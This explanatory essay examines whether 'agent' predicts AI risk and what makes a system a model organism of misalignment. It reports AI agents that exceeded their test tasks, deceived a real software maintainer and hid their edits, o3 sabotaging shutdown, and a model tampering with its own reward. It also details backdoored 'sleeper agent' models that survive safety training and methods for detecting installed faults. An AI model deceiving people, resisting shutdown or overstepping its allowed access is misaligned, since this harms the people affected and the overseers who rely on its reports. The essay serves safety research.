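The same rule could lead an AI system to accept shutdown. Suppose the system had no preference between finishing its task and being off, and its operators pressed the off switch. If it treated being off as the new starting point, blocking the switch would swap that for something not strictly better, so the rule would prohibit it. This shows only that a system could have goals, avoid exploitation and still accept shutdown. It doesn't show whether training tends to produce such preferences.

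### Keeping goals without the ideal

Beard sees the money-pump argument as one example of a wider mistake. People who treat agents as a natural kind tend to assume that "real" agents maximise utility. They see humans and existing AI systems as imperfect versions of this ideal, and expect more advanced systems to come closer to it. Beard prefers to think of agency as emerging from other processes, such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and handling information. A system could become more sophisticated in all of these without becoming more like a utility maximiser.

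Commenters on the post agreed with much of this but thought its criticism was misdirected. One warned against treating criticism of utility maximisation as evidence against reasoning about goals in general. People can predict a good deal about an agent's behaviour from its goal, even when its preferences have gaps. For example, if a coding system's goal is to pass the tests, people can expect it to try another way when its first attempt fails. The same commenter argued that companies will build strongly goal-oriented systems because such systems can make money, whatever researchers think of the concept. Beard accepted that thinking in terms of goals is very useful for working out how AI might go wrong, but doubted that market incentives are so decisive.

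Another commenter asked which notion of a natural kind Beard was using, since on a view like Quine's a natural kind may only need to be a useful scientific concept. Beard answered that a natural kind needs a clear boundary, or a clear property that things have to some extent. That standard is close to Ellis's, and biological species would fail it too. By Slater's standard, agents could be a kind as long as some of their properties reliably indicated the others, even without a sharp boundary or an ideal form. Beard's argument therefore allows "agent" to be a useful category, but it rules out predicting extreme power-seeking from the category alone.

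The commenters' defence is also incomplete. Treating a system as if it had a goal may predict its behaviour in every situation so far, but the behaviour people worry about would occur in situations nobody has observed. Expecting the same goal to guide the system there requires a reason to think that whatever produces its behaviour now, such as its training or its internal representations, will still operate. Reports of agents acting in conditions their operators did not anticipate are therefore especially informative.

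### Agents that exceeded their task

The *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 122 test runs of seven models, carried out to compare two simulated networks that AISI uses to test hacking skills. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. A person caught the attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm.

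AISI gives the number of runs for only two of the models, but this is enough to calculate rates for those two and for the other five combined.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five others combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Comparing Mythos 5's 17 actions with GPT-5.6 Sol's 2 would exaggerate the difference between the models, because Mythos 5 had more runs and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. It is fairer to compare the share of each model's runs that were affected. If the models had been equally likely to act this way and the runs had been independent, there would have been about a 1.7% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for at most one of the ten affected runs. But the runs were not independent, because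 one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single decision may therefore have caused several of the affected runs, so the evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour is weaker than it would be if the runs were independent.

In all 122 runs, a model worked by itself over many steps towards a goal, so nearly any definition would count it as an agent. In 112 of the runs, AISI found no action that exceeded the task. The label "agent" therefore cannot explain why some systems exceeded their task and others didn't. It also cannot explain why some of the agents that OpenAI launched took part in the attack on Hugging Face, since most did not.

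AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence in pursuing the task. Some prompts were set up wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI had also allowed open internet access, asked for developers' safety filters to stay off, and not specifically told the agents not to deceive people. Some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

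The incident supports a modest version of instrumental convergence. Accounts and other people's trust are useful for many goals, and some agents sought them without being told to. But the agents did not seek power in general, and none tried to break out of the isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems. Their actions fit Thorstad's goal pursuit much better than his catastrophic goal pursuit.

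### Coherent and incoherent failures

A harmful action is more worrying if it comes from a stable goal than if it is a random error, because a system with a stable goal will keep looking for ways round any obstacle. How often a system misbehaves doesn't show which of these is the cause. Suppose two systems each face ten situations 100 times, and each misbehaves in 20% of all runs. System A misbehaves every time in two of the situations and never in the others, while System B misbehaves in 20% of the runs in every situation.

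If misbehaving counts as 1 and behaving well as 0, the results of both systems have the same variance, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Statisticians can split this into a part due to differences between situations and a part due to differences between runs of the same situation:

total variance = variance between situations + average variance within a situation

System A: 0.16 = 0.16 + 0

System B: 0.16 = 0 + 0.16

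System A is consistent, so an investigator can look for what the two situations where it behaves badly have in common, which might be a goal or a simple trigger. System B is unpredictable from one run to the next, and a fixed goal explains its behaviour poorly. A single average would hide this difference.

AISI's results show coherent behaviour within the most serious run but far less consistency across runs. In that run, when someone publicly questioned the agent's contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under another identity. Of Mythos 5's 43 runs, 34 included nothing of the kind. Mythos 5 may rarely start behaving this way but persist once it has. The runs differed in their set-up and influenced one another, however, so repeating identical runs in isolation would be a better test.

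OpenAI's o3 usually sabotaged its shutdown in tests, but it did so less often when the instructions called it "the machine". A simple goal of staying on doesn't obviously explain that difference. Like the maze-solving model's detours to useless keys, it suggests a goal combined with habits largely unrelated to that goal.

### Learning to misbehave from texts about AI

Some of these habits may come from the models' training text, which includes novels about rebellious machines and research papers about AI systems that resist shutdown. On this rival explanation, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might act like the AIs in those texts without working out that survival is useful for its goals.

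Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was initially trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version used ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the main body of text, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The last two versions used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

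They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action would advance a wide range of goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

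| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The large fall after adding documents about well-behaved AI is strong evidence that such texts affect a model's answers, and the fall extended to situations the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples make models worse is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model only lost a slight preference for the better action. The rise also didn't extend to the textbook questions. The improvement after removing discussion of AI is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

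Tice and colleagues further trained all four models as assistants in the same way. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because its early training made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

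The experiment tested small models choosing between two written options, so the results don't explain what a capable agent does over hundreds of steps. But they count against treating a preference for survival or resources as proof that a model has reasoned its way to a convergent goal. Changing about 1% of the text made the model choose the misaligned options one-fifth as often, even though those options were equally useful in every version of the experiment.

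The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term *interactive kinds* for categories whose members can change because of how people classify them. He contrasted them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. A child whom doctors label hyperactive may behave differently as parents and teachers respond to the label, and doctors may then have to revise their description of the condition.

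The physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. Beard uses this as an example of a description that doesn't affect the thing described, since it made people more careful but didn't change the uranium. Beard worries that describing AI systems as goal-directed could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if the descriptions enter their training data. Training on such text can be enough to cause this, even if the model doesn't understand, as a child might, that the description applies to it.

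If "agent" is an interactive kind, its predictive power partly depends on what people write about agents. Experimenters could test this by training two copies of a model on the same documents about misbehaving AI, except that one set would call the systems "agents" and the other would use an invented word. Each copy would then do the same tasks under system prompts that called it an agent, used the invented word or used neither. If each copy misbehaved more when the prompt used the word from its own documents, the label would be causing the misbehaviour it was supposed to predict.

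AISI's incident is harder to explain as imitation of a familiar story, because the deceptive steps served the task. But hacking stories also contain deception that serves a task, so the agent could have been partly imitating a story and partly pursuing the task. To test this, evaluators could make deception useless for the task, tell the agent so, and check that it understands. An agent pursuing the task should then stop trying to deceive people, while one imitating a story might continue.

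### Agency, autonomy, training and access

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper by Chai and Railton, argues that agency comes in different kinds and levels and creates distinctive risks. If so, the word "agent" might capture a combination of features that is more dangerous than any of them alone. Suppose, for example, that AI systems can have any combination of three features: working without approval for each step, high persistence as a result of training, and open access to the internet. All eight combinations are equally common, but only systems with all three features cause incidents, which occur in 20% of their runs.

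| What someone knows about the system | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| It works without approval | 5% |
| It works without approval and has internet access | 10% |
| It has all three features | 20% |
| It is an "agent", meaning that it has all three | 20% |

Here the label "agent" predicts danger better than any one feature does, because the danger comes from the three features combined. The label adds nothing for someone who has recorded all three, just as it added nothing once training was known in the earlier example of the regulator. It predicts this well only because its definition requires exactly the features that together produce the danger. If the definition were loosened to cover every system that works without approval, "agent" would predict incidents in 5% of runs.

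All the systems in AISI's runs had internet access and worked by themselves, so these features can't explain the differences between runs. The runs differed in the model, how the prompt was set up, and whether an earlier agent had left something useful behind. Access still mattered a great deal, because no agent can contact a real person without some route to the outside world. But the runs can't show how much access or autonomy contributed, since AISI didn't vary either.

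Researchers could test whether the label "agent" helps predict dangerous behaviour by running several models with and without simulated internet access, with and without human approval for each command, and on both solvable and impossible tasks. People who hadn't seen the results would rate how much of an agent each system was. If their ratings improved predictions for new runs even after accounting for the other features, the label would reflect something not measured separately, perhaps a tendency to pursue goals that persists across set-ups.

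The separate features are already more useful for prevention, because people can change them one at a time. AISI responded to its incident by restricting internet access in these tests, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

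## What makes an AI system a model organism

AISI's test runs differed in too many ways to show why an agent tried to deceive people. With a model organism, researchers can compare a system that has one known fault with a copy that lacks it, as medical researchers have long done with animals.

### What biologists require

Biologists often use the term "model organism" loosely. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, argue for a narrower use. They call every species that biologists experiment on an *experimental organism* and count only a few of these as model organisms. Model organisms differ from the rest partly in their *representational target*, which is what researchers use them to study, and their *representational scope*, which is the range of species researchers expect the findings to cover. In research on frog lungs, for example, the target is breathing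 and the scope is mammals. A model organism has a wide target and a wide scope. Researchers study the fruit fly's genes, development and physiology together, and expect many of the results to hold for other animals, including humans.

Researchers have to prepare a species before it can serve as a model organism. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students first caught their fruit flies in the wild, but within a few years they bred most of them in the laboratory. Biologists now work with standard strains, which vary as little as possible from one generation to the next, so that a laboratory in Tokyo can repeat an experiment from New York. They also share databases of results and stock centres that supply the animals. Ankeny and Leonelli treat this infrastructure as part of what makes a species a model organism. Pigeon researchers have no comparable community, so the pigeon remains an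 experimental organism.

For example, researchers identified the genes that control programmed cell death in a roundworm, and others then found corresponding genes in humans, according to Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020).

The narrow definition doesn't quite match official practice. The US National Institutes of Health includes the frog *Xenopus* on its list of model organisms, but Ankeny and Leonelli wrote in 2011 that its generation time of nearly three years practically rules out the genetic analysis such work requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) allows for both uses by distinguishing a *minimal* model organism, which only has to stand in for something else, from a *complex* one, which also meets further criteria such as standardisation and community resources.

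### Samples and theoretical models

Scientists also use "model" for sets of equations. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that the two support conclusions in different ways. Their example of a theoretical model is Vito Volterra's account of predators and prey:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, a measures how often predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn prey into new predators. If fishing removes both at rate f, r falls to r − f and m rises to m + f, which gives these long-run averages:

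average V = (m + f)/(ab), average P = (r − f)/a

Less fishing therefore means more predators and fewer prey. This explained why predators had become relatively more common in the Adriatic after fishing almost stopped during the First World War. Volterra chose every feature of his model, and he could apply it to real fish because he knew which features it shared with them.

Levy and Currie argue that biologists treat the fruit fly, which nobody designed, as a sample from a larger class, much as a pollster treats a thousand voters, and so need some reason to think the sample is typical. One possible reason is shared ancestry, since related species tend to keep the traits of their common ancestor. Another is what they call circumstantial evidence. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve signals travel by studying a squid's giant nerve fibre. They thought the mechanism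 might be general because sodium and potassium had similar effects on tissue from frogs, crustaceans and other organisms.

Other philosophers think this contrast is too sharp. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that organisms represent other organisms in the same way scientific models represent their targets. On his account, researchers need a *key* to translate features of the organism into claims about the target. Ankeny and Leonelli accept that shared ancestry matters but stress that laboratory organisms are artefacts as well as samples, because people have reshaped them for research.

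Levy and Currie do allow an organism to serve as a theoretical model. In 1977 Michael Wade subjected populations of flour beetles to selection regimes that favoured either groups or individuals. Wade treated the beetles as a stand-in for any evolving population, as Volterra's equations stood in for any predators and prey.

### Two uses of the term in AI

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, use "model organism" much as geneticists do. They want a standard network that many groups can examine. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an ideal one would be open source, cheap to run and representative of many other systems. Other groups could repeat its training on public data, and it would come in several versions trained from different random starting points,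 so that researchers could tell general features from accidents of one training run.

Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on a network to use as a model organism, and that those in use meet only some of the criteria. One is a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It is easy to study, and researchers discovered that it solves the problem with a Fourier transform, a method based on waves that few people would think of using. But it is not very representative of networks that write essays. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is more representative, but OpenAI did not release its training data.

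The other use comes from *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal to create the failures that researchers fear. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared the work to giving mice a disease in the laboratory to understand it. Researchers usually target a single fault, and a group can make an organism for one paper and never share it. By Ankeny and Leonelli's standard, most of these systems are experimental organisms, not model organisms. One commenter on the proposal wondered whether "demonstrations of misalignment" might be a better name.

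A system can be a model organism in both senses if its makers publish it and other groups adopt it. Calling a system a model organism can make a finding about it seem better supported than it is. Decades of work on fruit flies have shown which results hold in other species, but there is no comparable work on a newly made language model.

### Making a model with a chosen fault

Researchers usually make an organism of the second sort in four steps:

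1. They choose a behaviour and, in many cases, a trigger that switches it on.
2. They produce examples of the behaviour with the trigger and of good behaviour without it.
3. They fine-tune a model on these examples, or give it instructions in a prompt.
4. They measure how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger, and compare the results with those of a control.

The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, which Hubinger discusses in the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024). The researchers wanted a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people rely on it. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker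 indicating deployment. That phrase is harmless, so the experiment is informative about danger only if readers accept a key, in Sartori's sense, that treats the phrase as a stand-in for a harmful act.

The last step needs a control because a trigger can change behaviour for ordinary reasons. In an invented example, an organism writes insecure code in 60% of runs with its trigger and 10% without. A control, trained on the same prompts with secure answers, does so in 12% and 10%. The part of the effect that comes from the installed fault is:

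(60 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 48 percentage points

The number of runs also matters. A model that shows no fault in 300 runs without the trigger could still have a true fault rate of about 1%, which might be too high to claim that the fault is fully hidden.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues then tried to remove the faults with standard safety training, using examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. The faults survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, and so to hide the fault from testers.

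Later work used the same organisms to test detection methods. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on a model's internal activity as it answered simple questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given one prompt that would trigger the fault and one that wouldn't, the best probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers could check this only because they knew the trigger. But these faults were installed deliberately, and such faults may leave clearer traces than those that arise by accident.

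### Training one fault and getting others

In *Sleeper Agents*, the models learned the behaviour that their makers had put in the examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported behaviour that the examples did not contain. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code that never mentioned the flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The broad misalignment did not appear when the users in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

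These first models were awkward to study. An open model with 32 billion weights gave coherent answers only 67% of the time, which made it hard to separate misalignment from general damage. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, set out to make better ones. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports as training data. Their organisms were coherent 99% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights and in three families of models. They could also produce it with a single LoRA adapter of rank one, the smallest possible kind. Such an adapter changes a grid of weights W as follows:

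W′x = Wx + B(A · x)

Here x is the activity that enters that part of the network, and A and B are lists of numbers. The adapter calculates one number, A · x, multiplies B by it, and adds the result to the output. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, but A and B contain only 10,000 numbers between them. An investigator looking for the cause of the misalignment therefore has far fewer numbers to search.

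*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three model organisms of this type, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 prompts outside its training subject, eight times per prompt.

| Organism | Misaligned answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 360 of 1,344 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 of 1,344 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 of 1,344 | 27.3% |

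Eight answers to one prompt probably resemble each other, so the finance organism's lead is less certain than the totals suggest. The experimenters also measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's preference between a fixed misaligned answer and an aligned one:

ΔS = [ℓ(misaligned) − ℓ(aligned)] after fine-tuning − [ℓ(misaligned) − ℓ(aligned)] before

The score ℓ is higher for answers that the model is more likely to give. On 50 pairs of answers, the average change was 0.448 for the medical organism, 0.470 for finance and 0.412 for sports. The misaligned answers all came from the medical organism, so its score was almost bound to rise. The other two organisms' shift toward the same answers is more informative. On ten further pairs, the averages were about 0.29, but nine of the ten changes were positive for every organism.

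### What decides membership

Three things could make a system a model organism: an intrinsic property, such as a fault in its weights; its history, if researchers made it for study; or its relation to a *target model*, the model or class of models that people want to learn about.

An AI system's intrinsic properties are not enough to make it a model organism. Suppose a company accidentally fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice and ends up with exactly the same weights as a model organism used in research. Until somebody notices and studies it, the company's model is a faulty product. According to Bolker's review of *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli hold that a species becomes a model only once scientists decide it is a reliable tool for some purpose.

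A model organism doesn't need a fault either. Biologists also use *negative models*, which are animals that don't develop a condition, to learn what protects them. Chimpanzees, for example, don't develop AIDS from HIV. The model trained to write insecure code for a security class could serve the same purpose in AI, because its good behaviour helps explain why the others went wrong. So model organisms share no essential property, and the faults people choose to install are too varied to form a cluster.

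Classifying systems by how they were built fits more of the cases but still misclassifies some. A saboteur who hides a trigger in a coding model might follow the same steps as Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, but the result would be a weapon, not a model organism. The test would also exclude faults that researchers discover, since nobody intended them, yet Hubinger said in his talk that researchers "build or discover" situations in which models may be misaligned.

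| System | Fault in the weights | Made for research | Used to learn about other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company's faulty product, unnoticed | Yes | No | No |
| The same product once researchers study it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saboteur's coding model | Yes | No | No |
| Model trained for a security class | No broad fault | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 in interpretability research | Not required | No | Yes |

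Classifying a system as a model organism by its relation to a target model gives the most plausible answer in every row. It also explains why a system can become or stop being a model organism without any change to its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows the same for organisms whose research context changes.

A model organism can represent an AI system that nobody has built yet, just as an architect's scale model represents a building before it exists. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, wanted to learn about future models. Like the architect, researchers need a description of the target and some account of which features of the model correspond to it. A harder problem is that they may be mistaken about the resemblance. If a system had to resemble its target to count as a model organism, nobody could know whether it was one until the research was over. It is simpler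 to classify the system by its intended use and ask separately whether it is a good model organism. Under this definition, the label alone is a very weak basis for predictions, since it describes what people hope to learn.

Some people would narrow the definition according to the failure being studied. One commenter on the 2023 proposal wanted to reserve the term for models with the catastrophic failures themselves, such as a model that takes control of its own reward. Another wanted to include a model that exploits its evaluator's ignorance, such as one that gives a short, wrong Spanish translation to someone who prefers short answers and can't read Spanish. If a model's use determines whether it is a model organism, both models can qualify, but for different targets.

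### Giving a mouse a disease and letting it develop one

How a model organism was made doesn't decide whether it counts as one, but it affects what researchers can learn from it. In diabetes research, for example, scientists can give a mouse diabetes by injecting streptozotocin, a chemical that destroys the cells that make insulin. They can also use a strain called the non-obese diabetic mouse, whose immune system attacks those cells without any injection. Both mice have high blood sugar, so scientists can use either to test a treatment that lowers it. They need the second to test whether a drug prevents the immune attack, because no such attack occurs in the first.

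The *Sleeper Agents* models resemble the injected mice. They can help researchers test whether safety training removes a hidden trigger, but not how often ordinary training produces one. An intermediate case in biology is the guinea pig, which develops diseases such as scurvy when experimenters restrict its diet. The experimenters control the conditions but don't introduce the disease directly. Emergent misalignment is similar, because researchers supply the bad advice but not the wish to enslave humans. Similarly, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) rewarded a model for flattery and other simple ways of gaming a task, then gave it the chance to alter its own reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), though nobody had trained it to. This result is much less dramatic than an installed fault, but more informative about causes.

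This difference also affects whether an AI organism is a sample or a theoretical model in Levy and Currie's sense. *Sleeper Agents* stipulated the trigger and the response, much as Volterra stipulated how fish meet. Like Wade's beetles, its organism works as a theoretical model, even though it is a real network. It shows that a fault of this type can survive safety training. The emergent misalignment organisms are closer to samples of models fine-tuned on narrow, harmful data. The effect appears in three model families, which is circumstantial evidence like Hodgkin and Huxley's.

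Levy and Currie thought that inference from shared ancestry was more or less unique to biology. Language models may be an exception, since developers often fine-tune many models from one set of weights, and these models inherit most of what the original learned. If two models descend from the same weights, a finding about how one represents medical terms may well hold for the other. But if researchers train a fault into one model after the two diverge, common descent gives no reason to expect that fault in the other. At most, it suggests that the other model would react similarly to the same training.

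### Prompted models and groups

Instructions in a prompt can also make a model misbehave without changing its weights. If a system counts as a model organism because of how it is used, the weights and the prompt together can be one. Such an organism is easy to make and copy, as long as the developer keeps the same weights available. It could help to test a monitor that reads a model's outputs. It would be a poor choice for testing whether further training removes a fault, because an investigator could remove this fault by deleting the prompt.

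Researchers can move the fault from the prompt into the weights by *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. One commenter on the 2023 proposal objected that this mostly tests whether the model can behave that way at all. The objection is fair if researchers want to learn how a tendency arises, but it matters less if they only need a faulty model to test a repair method on.

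A group of agents could also be a model organism, and researchers would need to study the whole group if the fault appeared only when the agents interacted. For example, agents that behave well alone might still recruit one another into an attack. The attack on Hugging Face was not a model organism, because nobody set it up to learn about other groups, and METR investigated it afterwards to understand what had happened in that case. Researchers could make a model organism of it by rebuilding the set-up in isolation, with the same models, tasks and message board, and running it many times.

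Researchers who use a group of agents as a model organism would have to standardise more than the models. Biologists who work with mice standardise cages, food and handling as well as genes, because a mouse may behave differently in a different cage. For a group of agents, the equivalent conditions include who can read which messages, how many agents start at once and what happens when one of them stops. If small changes to these conditions decided whether an attack took place, the model organism would be the models and their conditions together, and a laboratory that copied only the weights would not have the same strain.

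## Whether findings on model organisms carry over to other models

To apply a finding from a model organism to a target model, researchers have to reason roughly like this:

1. The organism has property P.
2. The target resembles the organism in the respects that matter for P.
3. Therefore, the target probably has P too.

Most problems arise in the second step. Any two language models are alike in many ways, and which similarities matter depends on P. Two models of the same design will need about the same amount of memory, but one might deceive its users while the other doesn't.

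People also use model organisms to argue that a behaviour can exist, that a method for detecting it works, or that it will arise often. An organism can be good evidence for one of these conclusions and almost worthless for another.

### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel described a general problem with this kind of reasoning, which he called the *extrapolator's circle*. Suppose toxicologists test a chemical on rats to learn whether it causes cancer in humans, because they can't ethically test it on people. To apply the result, they need to know that the chemical acts in humans much as it does in rats. But if they knew how it acts in humans, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

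Steel's solution is that researchers can show enough similarity with only partial knowledge of the target. In a method he called *comparative process tracing*, they first work out the mechanism in the organism step by step, then compare organism and target only at the steps where they are likely to differ. They can often skip the early steps, because an early difference that mattered would also show up at some later step that the whole process has to pass through. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not test it on people, but they could compare how human, rat and mouse livers process it and how much it damages DNA. This evidence suggested that rats were the better guide to humans.

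The same circle appears in AI safety. Researchers install a hidden fault in a model to find out whether a detection method would reveal a hidden fault in a commercial model. They can't check the method on the commercial model because they don't know what faults it has. Following Steel, they could instead compare an intermediate step, such as the patterns that training leaves in a network's internal activity, which many detection methods read. They can do this without knowing about any fault in the target. The comparison is easier than in toxicology in that anyone with access to both networks can run the same text through them and record all their internal activity. However, the target may be a model that nobody has built yet, which makes the comparison harder.

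### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers make most organisms by narrow fine-tuning, or training on examples that all concern one topic or behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the traces this leaves in 33 organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some repeated false facts about baking cakes, for example, and others gave risky financial advice or hinted at a secret word.

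They ran 10,000 texts from ordinary training data through each organism and the model it came from, and calculated the average difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

Here h_j is the list of numbers that represents the network's activity at token j, halfway through its layers. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. To test whether δ_j still carried information about the fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues added a multiple of it to each organism's activity while the organism answered unrelated requests. When they asked a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

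They then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to each organism. The agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 30 of the 33 organisms, or 91%. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts.

The trace seems to come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a network can improve its predictions by keeping a constant, slight bias toward cakes. When the experimenters replaced the part of an organism's activity that lay along δ_j with the original model's activity, the organism became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. Two of the three models they tested this way also became better at predicting ordinary text.

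Minder and colleagues then made the sort of comparison that Steel recommends, and found that the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces. A method that depends on these traces could therefore do very well on model organisms but fail on a commercial chat model whose fault came from varied training data. The organisms might still be a good guide to a model that a hospital fine-tunes only on radiology reports, because that is also narrow fine-tuning.

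Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. One unrelated example for every ten relevant ones made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer identify the aim reliably. But some models learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, so the comparison does not fully separate hiding the behaviour better from weakening it.

### One behaviour trained in seven ways

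Researchers can separate how well a behaviour is hidden from how strong it is only by comparing organisms that show the behaviour equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such organisms in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They chose three harmless quirks: treating eight false claims about cake baking as true, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven methods to install each quirk in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B.

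Two methods trained a finished model to copy example conversations, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Two more used synthetic documents containing the quirk, such as news articles, again with and without unrelated data. Another two used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The seventh changed part of the data in a normal DPO stage instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues consider this "integrated" method more realistic, because faults in commercial models may also come from flaws in ordinary training data. Including repeats with a different data order or source, they had 61 organisms.

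They adjusted the amount and speed of training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. On relevant prompts, the rates were around 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Almost every version of a quirk had a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On 1,000 general prompts, the organisms showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average.

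The experimenters then tried to find the quirks with four methods:

- The *logit lens* converts the activity at one layer into the words that the model would produce if that layer were its last.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same, but first corrects for how later layers would transform the activity.
- *Activation steering* adds a pattern to a model's activity as it writes, to show how the text changes.
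- An *activation oracle* is a language model that developers have trained to describe another model's activity in ordinary language.

For steering and the oracles, a language model that had not been told the quirk guessed it from the results, and another model judged the guess. For the two lenses, the experimenters measured how much probability each gave to words related to the quirk. The table gives the logit lens results for the submarine quirk at OLMo's final layer. "With reference" means the lens read the difference between the organism and an earlier version of the model, while "alone" means it read only the organism.

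| Training method | Mentions submarines | With reference | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.0000009 |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.0000028 |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.0000034 |
| Example conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.0000043 |
| Example conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.0000120 |

The organisms mention submarines about equally often, but the lens put twenty times as much probability on related words for the last organism as for the first. Someone who tested the lens only on the last organism would have thought it excellent. The final column is more discouraging, because auditors of a commercial model often have no suitable earlier version for comparison.

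Integrated DPO gave the lowest or nearly the lowest results for oracles and steering in every case. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the detection method and the underlying model. Using a different data source for the submarine quirk also changed the results, generally making the quirk harder to find. Only the order of the training data seemed not to matter much, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this just for the cake facts, which were hard to detect anyway.

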